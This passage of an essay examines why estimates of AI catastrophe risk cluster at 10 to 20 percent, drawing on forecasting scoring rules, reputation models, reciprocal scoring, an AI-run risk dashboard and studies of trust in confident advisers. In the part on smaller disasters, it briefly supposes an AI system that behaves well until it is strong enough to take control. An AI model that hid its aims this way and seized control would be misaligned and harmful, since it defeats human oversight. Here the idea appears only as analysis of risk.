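Multiplying the probabilities of separate steps can also put someone in the middle range unintentionally. Anyone who uses three steps and gives each a probability between about 46 and 58 percent will get a product between 10 and 20 percent. A person could do this sincerely, without trying to hedge the final number, while still feeling at every step that a moderate answer is the responsible one. Carlsmith had a related worry, that people tend to think scepticism is virtuous and so give low probabilities to claims of any kind. He therefore rephrased his steps as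 claims that things would go well.

### Why not 50 percent, or 0.1?

If we know almost nothing about how AI will turn out, it is not obvious why we should put the chance of catastrophe at 15 percent. In 2023 two well-known bloggers drew very different conclusions from the same ignorance.

The economist Tyler Cowen argued on his blog, Marginal Revolution, that no one can foresee the long-run effects of a radical technology, just as no one foresaw those of the printing press or fossil fuels. He called existential risk from AI a distant possibility, like every other specific future one might imagine. He wrote that people who argue about the future for long enough talk themselves into pessimism, because it is easier to describe destruction than to explain how a society will hold together. He concluded that we should go ahead with AI.

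Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to reason that because we have no idea what will happen, things will be fine. He compared AI to a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. We would have no idea what it would do, but we would still worry.

Cowen might have meant that things that kill all of humanity are very rare, so we need strong evidence before expecting one. Alexander answered that rarity depends on what we count. None of the hundred or so major inventions since agriculture has killed everyone, which suggests a base rate near 0. But he wrote that each time evolution produced a more intelligent successor to an earlier human species, the successor wiped out its predecessor, which suggests a rate near 100 percent. Cowen might instead have meant that doom is one of perhaps 100 possibilities, so its probability is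 about 1 percent. Alexander replied that nobody has divided the future into equally likely pieces. If we counted every story as equally likely, we could make the starship seem as safe as we liked by inventing more stories about friendly aliens.

Alexander's rule was that a person who is totally uncertain whether a statement is true should give it 50 percent, and that anyone with a different number needs an argument. His own number was 33 percent. But the rule has the same weakness as counting possibilities. A totally uncertain person would give doom 50 percent if the options were doom and no doom, but a third if they were doom, a golden age and something in between.

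Ignorance does not produce a number until we choose a starting probability. People who start in different places could all reach 15 percent by reasoning correctly, but they would need very different evidence. Someone who starts at 50 percent needs evidence about six times as likely if we are safe as if we are doomed. Someone who starts at 1 percent needs evidence about 17 times as likely if we are doomed as if we are safe, and from 0.1 percent the factor is about 176.

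A person who cannot choose a starting point can average over several, as Ana averaged over her pictures. If she gives 30 percent weight to a start of 50 percent and 70 percent weight to a start of 0.1 percent, she gets 15.1 percent. Honest ignorance can therefore lead to the middle range, but only if she also judges that doom is neither the default outcome nor a bizarre one. Cowen's remark about pessimism suggests that Ana's own estimate may be too high. If the dangerous picture seems likely partly because it is easy to describe, she should give it less than 20 percent weight. At 5 percent, her p(doom) would be 4.5 percent.

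### Does anything support the number?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that governments should not rely on any such figure. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), which they reposted in 2026, they went through the ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic.

An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from past accidents among similar drivers, whom forecasters call a reference class, but there is no such record for human extinction. Astronomers can estimate the risk from an asteroid larger than any observed because they understand how the frequency of impacts changes with asteroid size and have seen thousands of small impacts. We have no such theory of technological progress and politics.

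That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which a sceptic might trust if the forecaster had a good record. But Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a good record on elections is much evidence of skill at forecasting extinction. They also note that careful forecasters disagree widely. In a 2022 tournament, groups of experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another about extinction risks. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent.

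Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that track records cannot reveal a habit of exaggerating tiny risks. They considered two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1 percent. They calculated that if the two answered different sets of questions, it would take something like a hundred million forecasts, or a trillion under another scoring formula, to be fairly sure that the more accurate one would score better.

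This objection is weaker against middle-range estimates than against estimates near 1 percent. Someone who gave 15 percent to every one-in-a-million event would soon look badly calibrated, because if 15 percent were right, the chance that none of 30 such events happened would be below 1 percent. But the point about reference classes still stands.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published numbers are too high. People often go into AI research because they believe the technology can change the world, and their colleagues reinforce that belief. The forecasting community also overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways of doing good and has long worried about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor accept AI risk forecasts as an academic exercise but object to governments relying on them, because governments owe people a justification for restricting what they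 may do.

The philosopher John Stuart Mill and the economist John Maynard Keynes were also among those who doubted that one can give a probability to a unique event. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) present these doubts along with the reply that every event is unique in some way, and that how unusual it looks depends on the class we compare it with. They also showed that better methods make forecasts of one-off geopolitical events more accurate. It is hard to see how that could happen if such probabilities were meaningless, so this is good evidence that the forecasts can contain information, at least about events like elections and treaties.

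In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that probabilities are useful for policy even on questions like these. A summary under the same title gives two of Hickman's reasons. Stated probabilities let us see who keeps predicting AI progress accurately, and they can supplement scenario planning without replacing it.

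Narayanan and Kapoor are right that honest reasoning does not guarantee an accurate answer. As the Cosmos Institute explains, the theory of subjective probability requires only that a person's beliefs be consistent with one another. A consistent person can give 0.1 percent, 15 percent or 90 percent. But Narayanan and Kapoor's argument counts against all of these estimates, including the near-zero one that a government would be betting on if it ignored the risk.

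This argument also makes other explanations of a cluster more plausible, though it gives no reason to doubt anyone's sincerity. If evidence barely constrains the answer, a sincere person has little basis for rejecting a number suggested by colleagues or headlines.

### A range instead of a number

A person who cannot justify a single figure could give a range. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), by a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses the example of a six-sided die. We have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank, which suggests a 1 in 3 chance of rolling a star. But we know of only one star for certain, so the evidence supports a confidence of just 1 in 6, which Lohn calls Belief. The three hidden sides might all have stars, so the chance could be as high as 4 in 6, which Lohn calls Plausibility. The gap between Belief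 and Plausibility reflects what we do not know about the hidden sides.

Two experts could both put p(doom) at 25 percent with very different amounts of evidence. Lohn describes one whose evidence gives 25 percent support to catastrophe and 75 percent to safety, with nothing left unknown. Another might have evidence that gives 0.1 percent support to catastrophe and 0.3 percent to safety, with 99.6 percent left unknown. Both would say 25 percent because, in each case, the support for safety is three times the support for catastrophe. Lohn suggests that policymakers also ask how strong the evidence is on each side.

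If someone gives only a range, such as "1 to 40 percent", we cannot tell whether they would take a precaution that is worthwhile at 10 percent but not at 3. Carlsmith avoids this problem by giving a best estimate along with the range of answers he could imagine reaching. Ana could do the same by saying that her estimate is about 15 percent, averaged over a probable 1 percent and a less probable 70 percent.

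### Moderate numbers without a social motive

Forecasters can also give moderate numbers because their knowledge is noisy and incomplete. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) studied this with data from the forecasting tournament that produced the superforecasters. In its first year, 1,973 people answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 2012. Their average forecasts became more accurate when the researchers moved them closer to 0 or 100 percent.

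Random error near the ends of the scale is one way honest uncertainty can produce such a figure. Suppose the best possible estimate of some risk is 2 percent, or odds of 1 to 49, and half of a group overestimates the odds tenfold while the other half underestimates them tenfold. The first half then says 17 percent and the second 0.2 percent, for an average of 8.6 percent, even though the errors were balanced. Some sincere sceptics could reach the middle range in this way. In a large group with errors of many sizes, the median would stay close to 2 percent.

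The other cause affects the median as well. A forecaster who knows she is missing information will moderate her answer, since the missing facts might point the other way. Baron and colleagues model this as shrinking the logarithm of the odds toward zero, which corresponds to 50 percent. Suppose her evidence alone suggests 2 percent, or odds of 1 to 49. If she halves the logarithm, she takes the square root of the odds, which gives 1 to 7, or 12.5 percent.

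This much shrinkage would not be unusual. In the tournament data, multiplying the log odds of the median forecast by 1.78 gave the most accurate results for people who rated themselves as experts on a question. For non-experts the best factor was 2.34. Log odds that have been halved must be multiplied by 2 to restore them, and 2 lies between those factors.

Baron and colleagues do not regard this caution as a mistake, because each forecaster may be well calibrated given what she knows. But the average is too moderate, because the group knows more than any one member. If ten people each say 12.5 percent from different evidence, someone who had seen all of it could be much more confident that the event will not happen.

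This kind of compression cannot bring pessimists into the middle range, however. Someone whose evidence suggests 70 percent, and who halves her log odds, says 60 percent. To come down further, she would have to shrink toward a number lower than 50 percent. *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* recommends shrinking toward the base rate of the event instead. With a base rate of 10 percent, the same adjustment takes the pessimist from 70 to 34 percent and the sceptic from 2 to about 4.5 percent. With a base rate of 0.1 percent, the sceptic would go down to less than half a percent. The effect of missing information on p(doom) therefore depends on the choice of base rate, which is itself disputed.

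The correction is just as hard to apply. If we treated a p(doom) of 15 percent like an expert median in the tournament and multiplied its log odds by 1.78, we would get about 4 percent. But *Extremizing and Antiextremizing* found that, across several data sets, the average needed to move the other way, toward the base rate, in between 18 and 73 percent of cases. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, which reports good results on Metaculus questions, hesitantly recommends using the historical rate when it is fairly constant, but extinction has no such rate. People who estimate p(doom) have also read many of the same arguments, so pooling their answers adds less information than if they had each studied different evidence.

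## What do forecasting scores reward when the event is human extinction?

Forecasters in a tournament have good reason to report what they believe, because the organisers later compare every forecast with what happened. That reason disappears when the event is human extinction, because forecasts can be scored only if it doesn't happen. The same scoring formulas then give the best score to a forecast of zero, and a forecaster's main reward for any number is what other people think of her.

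### How a proper score rewards honesty

Forecasting tournaments usually grade answers with a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives a forecaster her best expected score when she reports exactly what she believes. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (2023) gives the Brier score as the standard example. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 15 percent scores 0.85² = 0.7225 if the event happens and 0.15² = 0.0225 if it does not.

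Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster's loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what actually happened. For a forecast of 15 percent, the loss is −ln 0.15 = 1.90 if the event happens and −ln 0.85 = 0.16 if it does not. For a forecast of 0, the loss is infinite if the event happens.

The proof that honesty is best under the Brier score takes only a few lines. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is p and reports q. Her expected loss is

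p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term p(1 − p) does not depend on her report, q. The term (q − p)² is zero if she reports her belief, p, and positive otherwise, so she should report q = p.

A forecaster who understates her probability to seem moderate should expect a worse score under both the Brier and logarithmic rules. If she believes 50 percent and reports 50, her expected Brier loss is 0.25. If she reports 15 instead, it rises to 0.35² + 0.25 = 0.3725, about 1.5 times as much, and her expected logarithmic loss rises from 0.69 to 1.03.

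The Brier penalty for hedging by sceptics is small, though. Someone who believes 1 percent and reports 10 percent adds only 0.09² = 0.0081 to her expected loss. The logarithmic score is stricter, and the same report more than doubles her expected loss, from 0.056 to 0.127. A forecaster could round small risks up to 10 percent for years in a Brier-scored tournament with little harm to her score.

These results assume that the forecaster cares only about the expected score, not about risk. Lehmann (2024) mentions this condition in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a review of ways to reward honest answers that nobody can check. He also explains that honesty can remain the best strategy even when a forecast is unlikely to be checked. If a journal asks experts whether ten studies would replicate but can repeat only one, chosen at random, each forecast has a one in ten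 chance of counting. This divides every expected loss by ten, so the honest answer is still the best one.

### Scores that only survivors can collect

Extinction is different because whether a forecast gets scored depends on the outcome. Lehmann gives the example of a manager who asks an employee how likely the firm is to go bankrupt next quarter, and promises to pay her for accuracy when the quarter is over. If the firm goes bankrupt, the employee gets nothing however accurate she was. She therefore has reason to care only about the case in which the firm survives, where the most accurate forecast is zero. Lehmann applies the same reasoning to global catastrophes.

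If people score a forecast of extinction only when they survive, the p(1 − q)² part of the Brier calculation drops out. The expected loss is then (1 − p)q², which is smallest at q = 0 whatever the forecaster believes. The logarithmic score has the same flaw. Here are the expected Brier losses for someone who believes 50 percent:

| What she says | Expected loss if someone always scores her | Expected loss if only survivors score her |
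|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2500 | 0.1250 |
| 15% | 0.3725 | 0.0113 |
| 0% | 0.5000 | 0 |

If a forecaster believes the chance of extinction is 50 percent, reporting 15 percent instead raises her expected Brier loss by about half. If forecasts are scored only when humanity survives, reporting 15 percent cuts her expected loss by 91 percent.

Some disasters that count as doom would leave survivors, and a few of them might still score old forecasts. If a forecaster has a chance s of being scored after doom, she does best by multiplying her odds of doom by s before reporting them. For example, if she believes doom is 50 percent likely and s is 18 percent, her best report is about 15 percent. Probably nobody chooses a p(doom) by this calculation, but in general forecasters do best by leaning toward the outcome after which their score counts more.

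Real forecasting platforms have made a similar mistake in the other direction. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) analyses a Brier score multiplied by each person's participation rate, the share of a question's lifetime during which they were forecasting. Someone who forecasts for only the first ten days of a 100-day question has a participation rate of 100 percent if the event happens by day 10 and closes the question, but 10 percent if the question runs its full length. Their score therefore counts ten times as much if the event happens early. If they think the event has a 5 percent chance of happening in those ten days and no chance afterwards, they get the best expected score by forecasting about 34 percent. Forecasts on whether Prayut Chan-o-cha would stop being prime minister of Thailand before 23 April 2021 were broadly consistent with this incentive, though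 one question is little evidence.

Contests designed to reward honest forecasts can still reward misreporting. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) examines a design in which forecasters do best by reporting their true beliefs, provided that seeing one another's forecasts would not change those beliefs. If it would, honest reporting may no longer be best. In one worked example, a forecaster expects her score to be weighted by 0.6 if the event happens and by 0.448 if it does not. If she believes the probability is 50 percent, she does best by reporting about 57 percent.

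### A simple model of reputation

Nobody can score a p(doom) after an extinction, so any rewards for stating one must come beforehand, from colleagues, employers, journalists and readers. Tim Harford, a Financial Times columnist, wrote in September 2026 that people make forecasts for many reasons besides informing decisions, such as small talk, attention and reputation. His example is Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster whose attempt to apply Newton's ideas to the economy did not work especially well, but who did well by heavily advertising his more successful forecasts. Nobody could advertise a correct forecast of extinction, so a forecaster's reputation has to depend on how her number sounds to people now.

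The following model of that reputation is an illustration, not an estimate of how anyone behaves. Suppose a speaker believes p, and the people she wants to impress respect the number m. She chooses the report q that minimises

(q − p)² + k(q − m)².

The first part is the cost of departing from her own belief. It equals the extra Brier loss she would expect from dishonesty under ordinary scoring, but with no scorekeeper it can only stand for something like her conscience. The second part is the cost of departing from the respected number, and k is how much that matters to her compared with honesty. Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives 2(q − p) + 2k(q − m) = 0, so

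q = (p + km)/(1 + k).

Her report is an average of her belief and the respected number, with k times as much weight on the respected number. The table shows what three people would report if m is 10 percent.

| Private belief | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5.5% | 7.8% | 8.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 30% | 20% | 15% |
| 90% | 90% | 50% | 30% | 20% |

At k = 7, people whose beliefs are 89 percentage points apart give answers only 11 points apart. The person who believes 1 percent would probably round 8.9 up to 10, so all three would appear to agree that the risk is between 10 and 20 percent.

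In this model, people with much higher estimates report 20 percent or less only if they care a great deal about reputation. Someone who believes 50 percent does so only if k is at least 3, and someone who believes 90 percent only if k is at least 7. A k of 7 means that she minds being a given distance from the respected number seven times as much as being the same distance from her own estimate. Some people may care that much, but we have no measurement of k for AI risk.

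With m at 10 percent and k at 7, the model cannot describe everyone on the public list of 39 estimates. Even someone certain of doom would say only about 21 percent, yet ten of the 39 gave 70 percent or more. If the respected number m is also 10 percent for those ten, k is at most one half for each of them. More plausibly, they want the respect of people whose own numbers are higher.

The model also takes the respected number as given. Suppose instead that m is the average of what everyone in the group says. Three people who believe 1, 50 and 90 percent have an average belief of 47 percent. If k is 7, they will say about 41, 47 and 52 percent, which are closer together but have the same average. Wanting to agree with one's peers therefore does not by itself favour 10 to 20 percent. A number in that range has to become respectable first, which could happen if a few influential people gave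 honest estimates there.

Squaring the distance from m is another arbitrary choice. It makes the penalty for small departures from the respected number almost zero, so nobody with a different belief reports exactly that number. A penalty proportional to the distance produces a different pattern. Suppose the penalty is 20 for each percentage point between a person's stated estimate and m, plus, as before, the square of the number of points between the stated estimate and the person's belief. Everyone then moves up to 10 points toward m, stopping if they reach it. If m is 10, people who believe anything from 0 to 20 percent all say exactly 10, while those who believe 50 and 90 say 40 and 80. This looks more like the public list, with its cluster at exactly 10 and its many high estimates, but so does the pattern honest rounding would produce.

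### Why forecasters copy each other, and why they don't

In *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein explained why concern for reputation might make professionals copy one another. In their model, managers choose investments in turn. Some managers are smart and others are not, and nobody knows which are which. Smart managers receive real information about an investment, so they tend to receive the same information, while the others receive noise. If the second manager makes the same choice as the first, this is some evidence that both are smart. If the investment then fails, observers will be more inclined to blame bad luck, since both managers made the same mistake. So the second manager may copy the first even when his own information points the other way.

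In that model, observers eventually learn whether the investment succeeded, which limits how much a manager's reputation can gain from agreeing with others. People judging a p(doom) estimate have no such result to go on. If they reason like the model's observers, they will have to rely more on whether the speaker agrees with people they already consider smart.

Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen's *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (2006) models forecasters who want to appear well informed to an audience that will compare their forecasts with the outcome. If the audience takes every forecast at face value, forecasters shade their answers toward what everyone expected beforehand. An unusual forecast is more likely to come from someone with poor information, because the truth is usually closer to expectations. If the audience understands this and allows for it, forecasters cannot gain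 by shading, but they also cannot convey exactly what they believe, so their forecasts become less precise. If something similar happens with p(doom), listeners might learn from "10 percent" only that the speaker is worried but not very pessimistic.

The other incentive comes from contests that only the most accurate forecaster wins, and it pushes forecasts apart. Suppose ten forecasters all believe that an event has a 15 percent chance, and the one with the best score wins a prize, which is split if there is a tie. If all ten report 15 percent, each gets a tenth of the prize. If one of them reports 14 percent instead, she wins the whole prize whenever the event does not happen, which she thinks is 85 percent likely. The others have the same reason to move away from 15, so the forecasts end up more spread out than the beliefs.

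Competition for attention may have a similar effect, since a reporter looking for a striking quotation has more use for someone who says 95 percent than for another person who says 15 percent. We therefore cannot infer from the theory whether concern for reputation narrows or widens the range of p(doom) estimates unless we know whether the speaker is trying to appear competent or to stand out.

Studies of financial and economic forecasters have found both clustering around the consensus and bold departures from it. Harrison Hong, Jeffrey Kubik and Amit Solomon found in 2000 that inexperienced stock analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after bold forecasts, even when their forecasts were equally accurate. The inexperienced analysts also stayed closer to the consensus. Owen Lamont found in 2002 that economic forecasters made more radical forecasts as they grew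 older and more established, and that these forecasts were generally less accurate. If AI researchers are similar, junior ones should cluster more than famous ones. But the comparison may not hold, because people who estimate p(doom) don't soon learn whether they were right, as analysts and economists do.

The most relevant numbers on extinction itself come from the 2022 tournament among experts and superforecasters. The organisers would have to wait decades to score the long-run forecasts, so they also asked participants to predict the other participants' answers. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) compares the best fifth of participants at this with the worst fifth. Among superforecasters, the best predictors put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4 percent, and the worst at 7 percent. Among experts, the figures were 1.1 and 32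 percent.

The participants who best predicted their peers' opinions gave estimates well below the middle range. They may also have understood their opponents' arguments better, and this understanding may have lowered their estimates. Conformity would produce a similar pattern if people who knew the group's opinion moved toward it. The false-consensus effect, a common bias of assuming that other people share one's own opinion, could also explain the pattern. If most participants gave low estimates, anyone with a low estimate who assumed that the others agreed would predict them well without understanding them.

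### Paying people to predict each other

One proposal for restoring accountability is to score forecasters on how well they predict other people's answers. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) recommends this for extreme risks, because ordinary tournaments give feedback too slowly to be useful. Forecasters may then ignore what they know and guess what everyone else will say. Lehmann illustrates this with a computer game in which two players earn points for giving a picture the same label. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx should type "lynx", because her partner probably does not know the species.

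Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed a version meant to avoid that problem. The organisers recruit forecasters with good records, divide them into two independent groups, and reward each one for coming close to the other group's median forecast. If everyone expects the other group to work hard and answer accurately, the best way to predict its median is to work out the right answer.

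Other outcomes can also be stable. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who win a prize if they all give the same number of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all say 0 without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. Once all three agree, none of them gains by changing their answer, even if it is wrong. But only 500 million is stable if everyone knows that at least one of the three always does the careful work, and expects anyone who does that work to reach the same number.

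Astral Codex Ten made the same case less formally in *Mantic Monday 11/15*, arguing that people who expect one another to aim for accuracy will naturally coordinate on it. That seems plausible for pandemics, but less so for AI. Careful people did not converge on one answer in the 2022 tournament, even after months of argument. If forecasters do not expect careful work to lead everyone to the same number, they could coordinate on a widely published figure such as 10 percent instead.

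Suppose a forecaster believes the risk is 50 percent and expects the other group's median to be 10 percent. Reciprocal scoring rewards her for saying 10. The reputation model gives the same result if we remove the honesty term and leave only the distance from m. Karger and colleagues recognise that forecasters who expect their colleagues to be biased might not report their true beliefs, but answer that people will not expect much bias from forecasters with strong records. That is a good answer for questions similar to those on which the forecasters earned their records, but extinction is not one of them.

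They also considered a forecaster who has read an important article in a language few others know. She would have a reason to ignore it, since the other group probably has not seen it. Their solution is to use large groups. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10 percent chance of finding the article, the chance that nobody finds it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent. Large groups help with facts that others might discover, but they do not help a forecaster who has read the same material as everyone else and draws a more pessimistic conclusion from it.

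Karger's team randomly assigned 1,284 people recruited online to three groups, each of which answered ten forecasting questions. One group was paid for accuracy under a proper scoring rule, another was paid under reciprocal scoring, and the third had no incentive to be accurate. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the third. But Lehmann points out that people in the reciprocal group were predicting a separate team of superforecasters rather than one another, and may have regarded that team as the best available guide to the truth. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about what happens when people who distrust each other's judgement have to predict each other.

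In a second study, highly accurate forecasters predicted one another's estimates of how 13 US government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. They converged on a ranking that Karger and colleagues thought held up well in hindsight. The convergence alone would be weak evidence that the ranking was accurate, because the scoring rewarded it.

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods of rewarding answers that nobody can check. He reports that one related method, which scores people against a combination of other people's answers, made forecasts of unlikely events about as accurate as Brier scoring did. But he does not yet recommend using any of these methods in science, policy or business, because the evidence is sparse and most people find them hard to understand.

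### Forecasting smaller disasters

Another approach is to forecast harms that would leave many people alive to score the forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (September 2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard on which AI models forecast disasters of various sizes. It covers AI-related incidents, human-caused epidemics, cyberattacks and AI systems that act against their makers' intentions. One of its thresholds is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, and the largest is a catastrophe that kills at least 10 percent of humanity.

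At launch the dashboard used four models: GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model searches the web, reads sources and submits its probabilities with a short explanation every week. The headline forecast is the median of the four models' probabilities. The table compares the launch figures for a catastrophe caused by AI with the answers the institute's panel of human experts gave to a similar question in May and June 2026.

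| AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10 percent of humanity | AI models | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

We will not be able to score the 2100 forecasts for a long time, and scoring the 2030 ones will tell us little, because almost any sensible forecaster would give a figure near zero. Questions about smaller disasters should be more informative. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the human panel also answered questions about a smaller-scale AI harm event and about financial losses from cybercrime. A forecaster who would rather sound moderate than be accurate on such questions can expect a worse score, because people will be alive to score her whether or not the event happens.

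That does not give her a reason to be honest about extinction. She could give her true estimate for an incident with 100,000 deaths and still say 15 percent for extinction when she believes 50. Listeners could detect this only if they knew how the two risks should be related. Harford suggests that we might well learn something about larger losses from smaller ones, as we would if large AI disasters were rarer versions of small ones. But an AI system that behaved well until it was strong enough to take control would give little warning. A forecaster who expects that could consistently give low probabilities to small disasters and a high one to extinction.

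According to *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan advises the institute's human panel and thinks it is extremely valuable, though he considers AI extinction forecasts too unreliable for policy.

Using AI models as forecasters removes some human motives, such as the wish to impress colleagues. The institute also reports that an AI model matched superforecasters on its forecasting benchmark in July 2026. But Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* cautions that we do not know how quickly this skill declines on less traditional questions. About a year earlier, the institute tested models on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens, and they did significantly worse. AIRO also includes conditional questions. When each model assumed that AI capabilities would improve faster than it had forecast,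 its forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of about 1.4.

The models' 12.3 percent for 2100 is within the middle range, while the human experts' 5 percent is well below it. The models' estimate may be better reasoned than the experts', but the models also search the web before answering, so their number may agree with the best-known human estimates partly because the searches turned up those estimates.

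## Which audiences reward a hedged estimate, and which punish it?

People who cannot check a forecast tend to trust the forecaster who sounds surest, so a general audience gives a speaker little reason to hedge. Forecasters and rationalists are more critical of extreme numbers, but their writing about confidence allows a much wider range than 10 to 20 percent. The reputation model took the number that listeners respect as given, but experiments on advisers and public reactions to p(doom) estimates give some idea of what it might be.

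### Confidence when nobody checks

Paul Price and Eric Stone's *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004) describes three experiments in which college students read two fictional financial advisers' judgements about whether each of several stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser.

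Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), an early announcement of the work, reports that two-thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident adviser, though the advisers were right about the same number of the 24 stocks they judged.

A proper scoring rule would have given the cautious adviser the better score. Suppose two advisers each lean the right way on 9 of 12 stocks. One always gives 75 percent to the side he favours, and the other always gives 95 percent. The cautious adviser is perfectly calibrated, and his average Brier score is 0.19. The bold adviser's is 0.23, which is worse because the rule heavily penalises his confidence on the three stocks he got wrong.

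Price and Stone attribute the preference to a "confidence heuristic", the assumption that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. In the third experiment, the advisers' confidence even affected how many correct judgements the students thought each had made.

If listeners judge AI forecasters in the same way, they should be more impressed by someone who says 1 percent or 99 percent than by someone who says 15 percent. That is evidence against the idea that moderate numbers win respect everywhere. However, a third of the students did not choose the bold adviser, and choosing a stock adviser is very different from judging a prediction about extinction.

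### When the confident speaker turns out to be wrong

Listeners can prefer a confident speaker to an uncertain one, then reverse that preference once they see a mistake. Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues showed this with invented court cases in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007). Jarrett describes the study in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (2007). Each of 48 students read one of four versions of a transcript. The key witness was either absolutely sure or admitted to being uncertain, and in half the versions the witness got the time of a theft wrong by an hour and a half. Students who saw no mistake found the sure witness more credible, while those who saw the mistake found the uncertain witness more credible.

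Only about 12 students read each version, but a second experiment with 103 people gave the same result. Participants judged two witnesses who disagreed about a car accident, and at first they believed the confident one. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, participants found the unconfident one more credible.

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tried to reconcile these results with Price and Stone's. Participants guessed people's weights from photographs of the head and shoulders, then revised their guesses after hearing from a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body. The adviser named a ten-pound band and said how likely it was to be right. Some participants had a confident adviser, who was 95 percent sure on average, and others had an unconfident one, who averaged 30 percent. In each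 group, the adviser was right about five photographs in a row for half of the participants and wrong about all five for the other half.

In the first study, 184 participants learned the true weight after each of those photographs. In the second, 377 participants either received this feedback for free, never received it, or could pay for it. The table shows how credible participants found their advisers, and higher numbers mean more credible.

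| What participants learned | Adviser's record | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answers (first study) | Right every time | 4.00 | 3.67 |
| The answers (first study) | Wrong every time | 2.23 | 2.84 |
| The answers (second study) | Right every time | 4.41 | 4.27 |
| The answers (second study) | Wrong every time | 2.39 | 2.98 |
| Nothing (second study) | Both records combined | 3.54 | 3.20 |

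When participants knew the answers, confidence clearly hurt inaccurate advisers and helped accurate ones only a little. For accurate advisers, the difference of 0.14 in the second study could easily be chance. When participants never learned the answers, they rated the confident adviser higher whether he was right or wrong. They also moved about 93 percent of the way from their own guess to his advice, compared with 60 percent for the unconfident adviser.

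People were also less inclined to check a confident adviser. Participants who could buy feedback had to give up one lottery ticket each time, and they could earn at most two per photograph. Among them, 53 percent of those with an unconfident adviser bought feedback at least once, compared with 35 percent of those with a confident adviser.

A person listening to a p(doom) estimate is in much the same position as the participants who never learned the answers. By these results, a speaker who is sure that AI will or will not kill everyone should be more persuasive than one who hedges, and listeners should be less likely to look into that speaker's record. Many people who give p(doom) estimates have also predicted how fast AI would improve, so listeners could check those predictions. Tenney's results suggest that anyone who was confidently wrong about them would lose more credibility than someone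 who had expressed doubt.

### An uncertain forecast from a sure speaker

A person can confidently give a moderate probability. "There is a 15 percent chance" and "I'm not sure, but maybe 15 percent" give the same estimate, but the first sounds more confident. Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons's *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018) distinguishes uncertainty about an event from an adviser's lack of confidence. In its 11 studies, 4,806 participants received advice about an uncertain event and then rated the advice or chose between two advisers.

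In several of the studies, people predicted the results of that day's basketball or baseball games. Gaertig and Simmons based all the advice on betting markets, so it was good, and they varied only the wording. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) and a post on an economics blog, *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), report the wordings and how people rated them.

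| How the adviser put it | Rating, compared with saying flatly that the Cubs will win |
|---|---|
| Not sure, but thinks the Cubs will win | Lower |
| The Cubs will probably win | Lower |
| "X percent confident" that the Cubs will win | About the same |
| A 57 percent chance that the Cubs will win | Higher |
| About a 57 percent chance that the Cubs will win | Higher |

People disliked advisers who doubted themselves but did not dislike numerical probabilities. When participants had to choose between an adviser who gave a flat prediction and one who gave an approximate percentage, 82.4 percent chose the percentage when it came second and 83.8 percent chose it when it came first.

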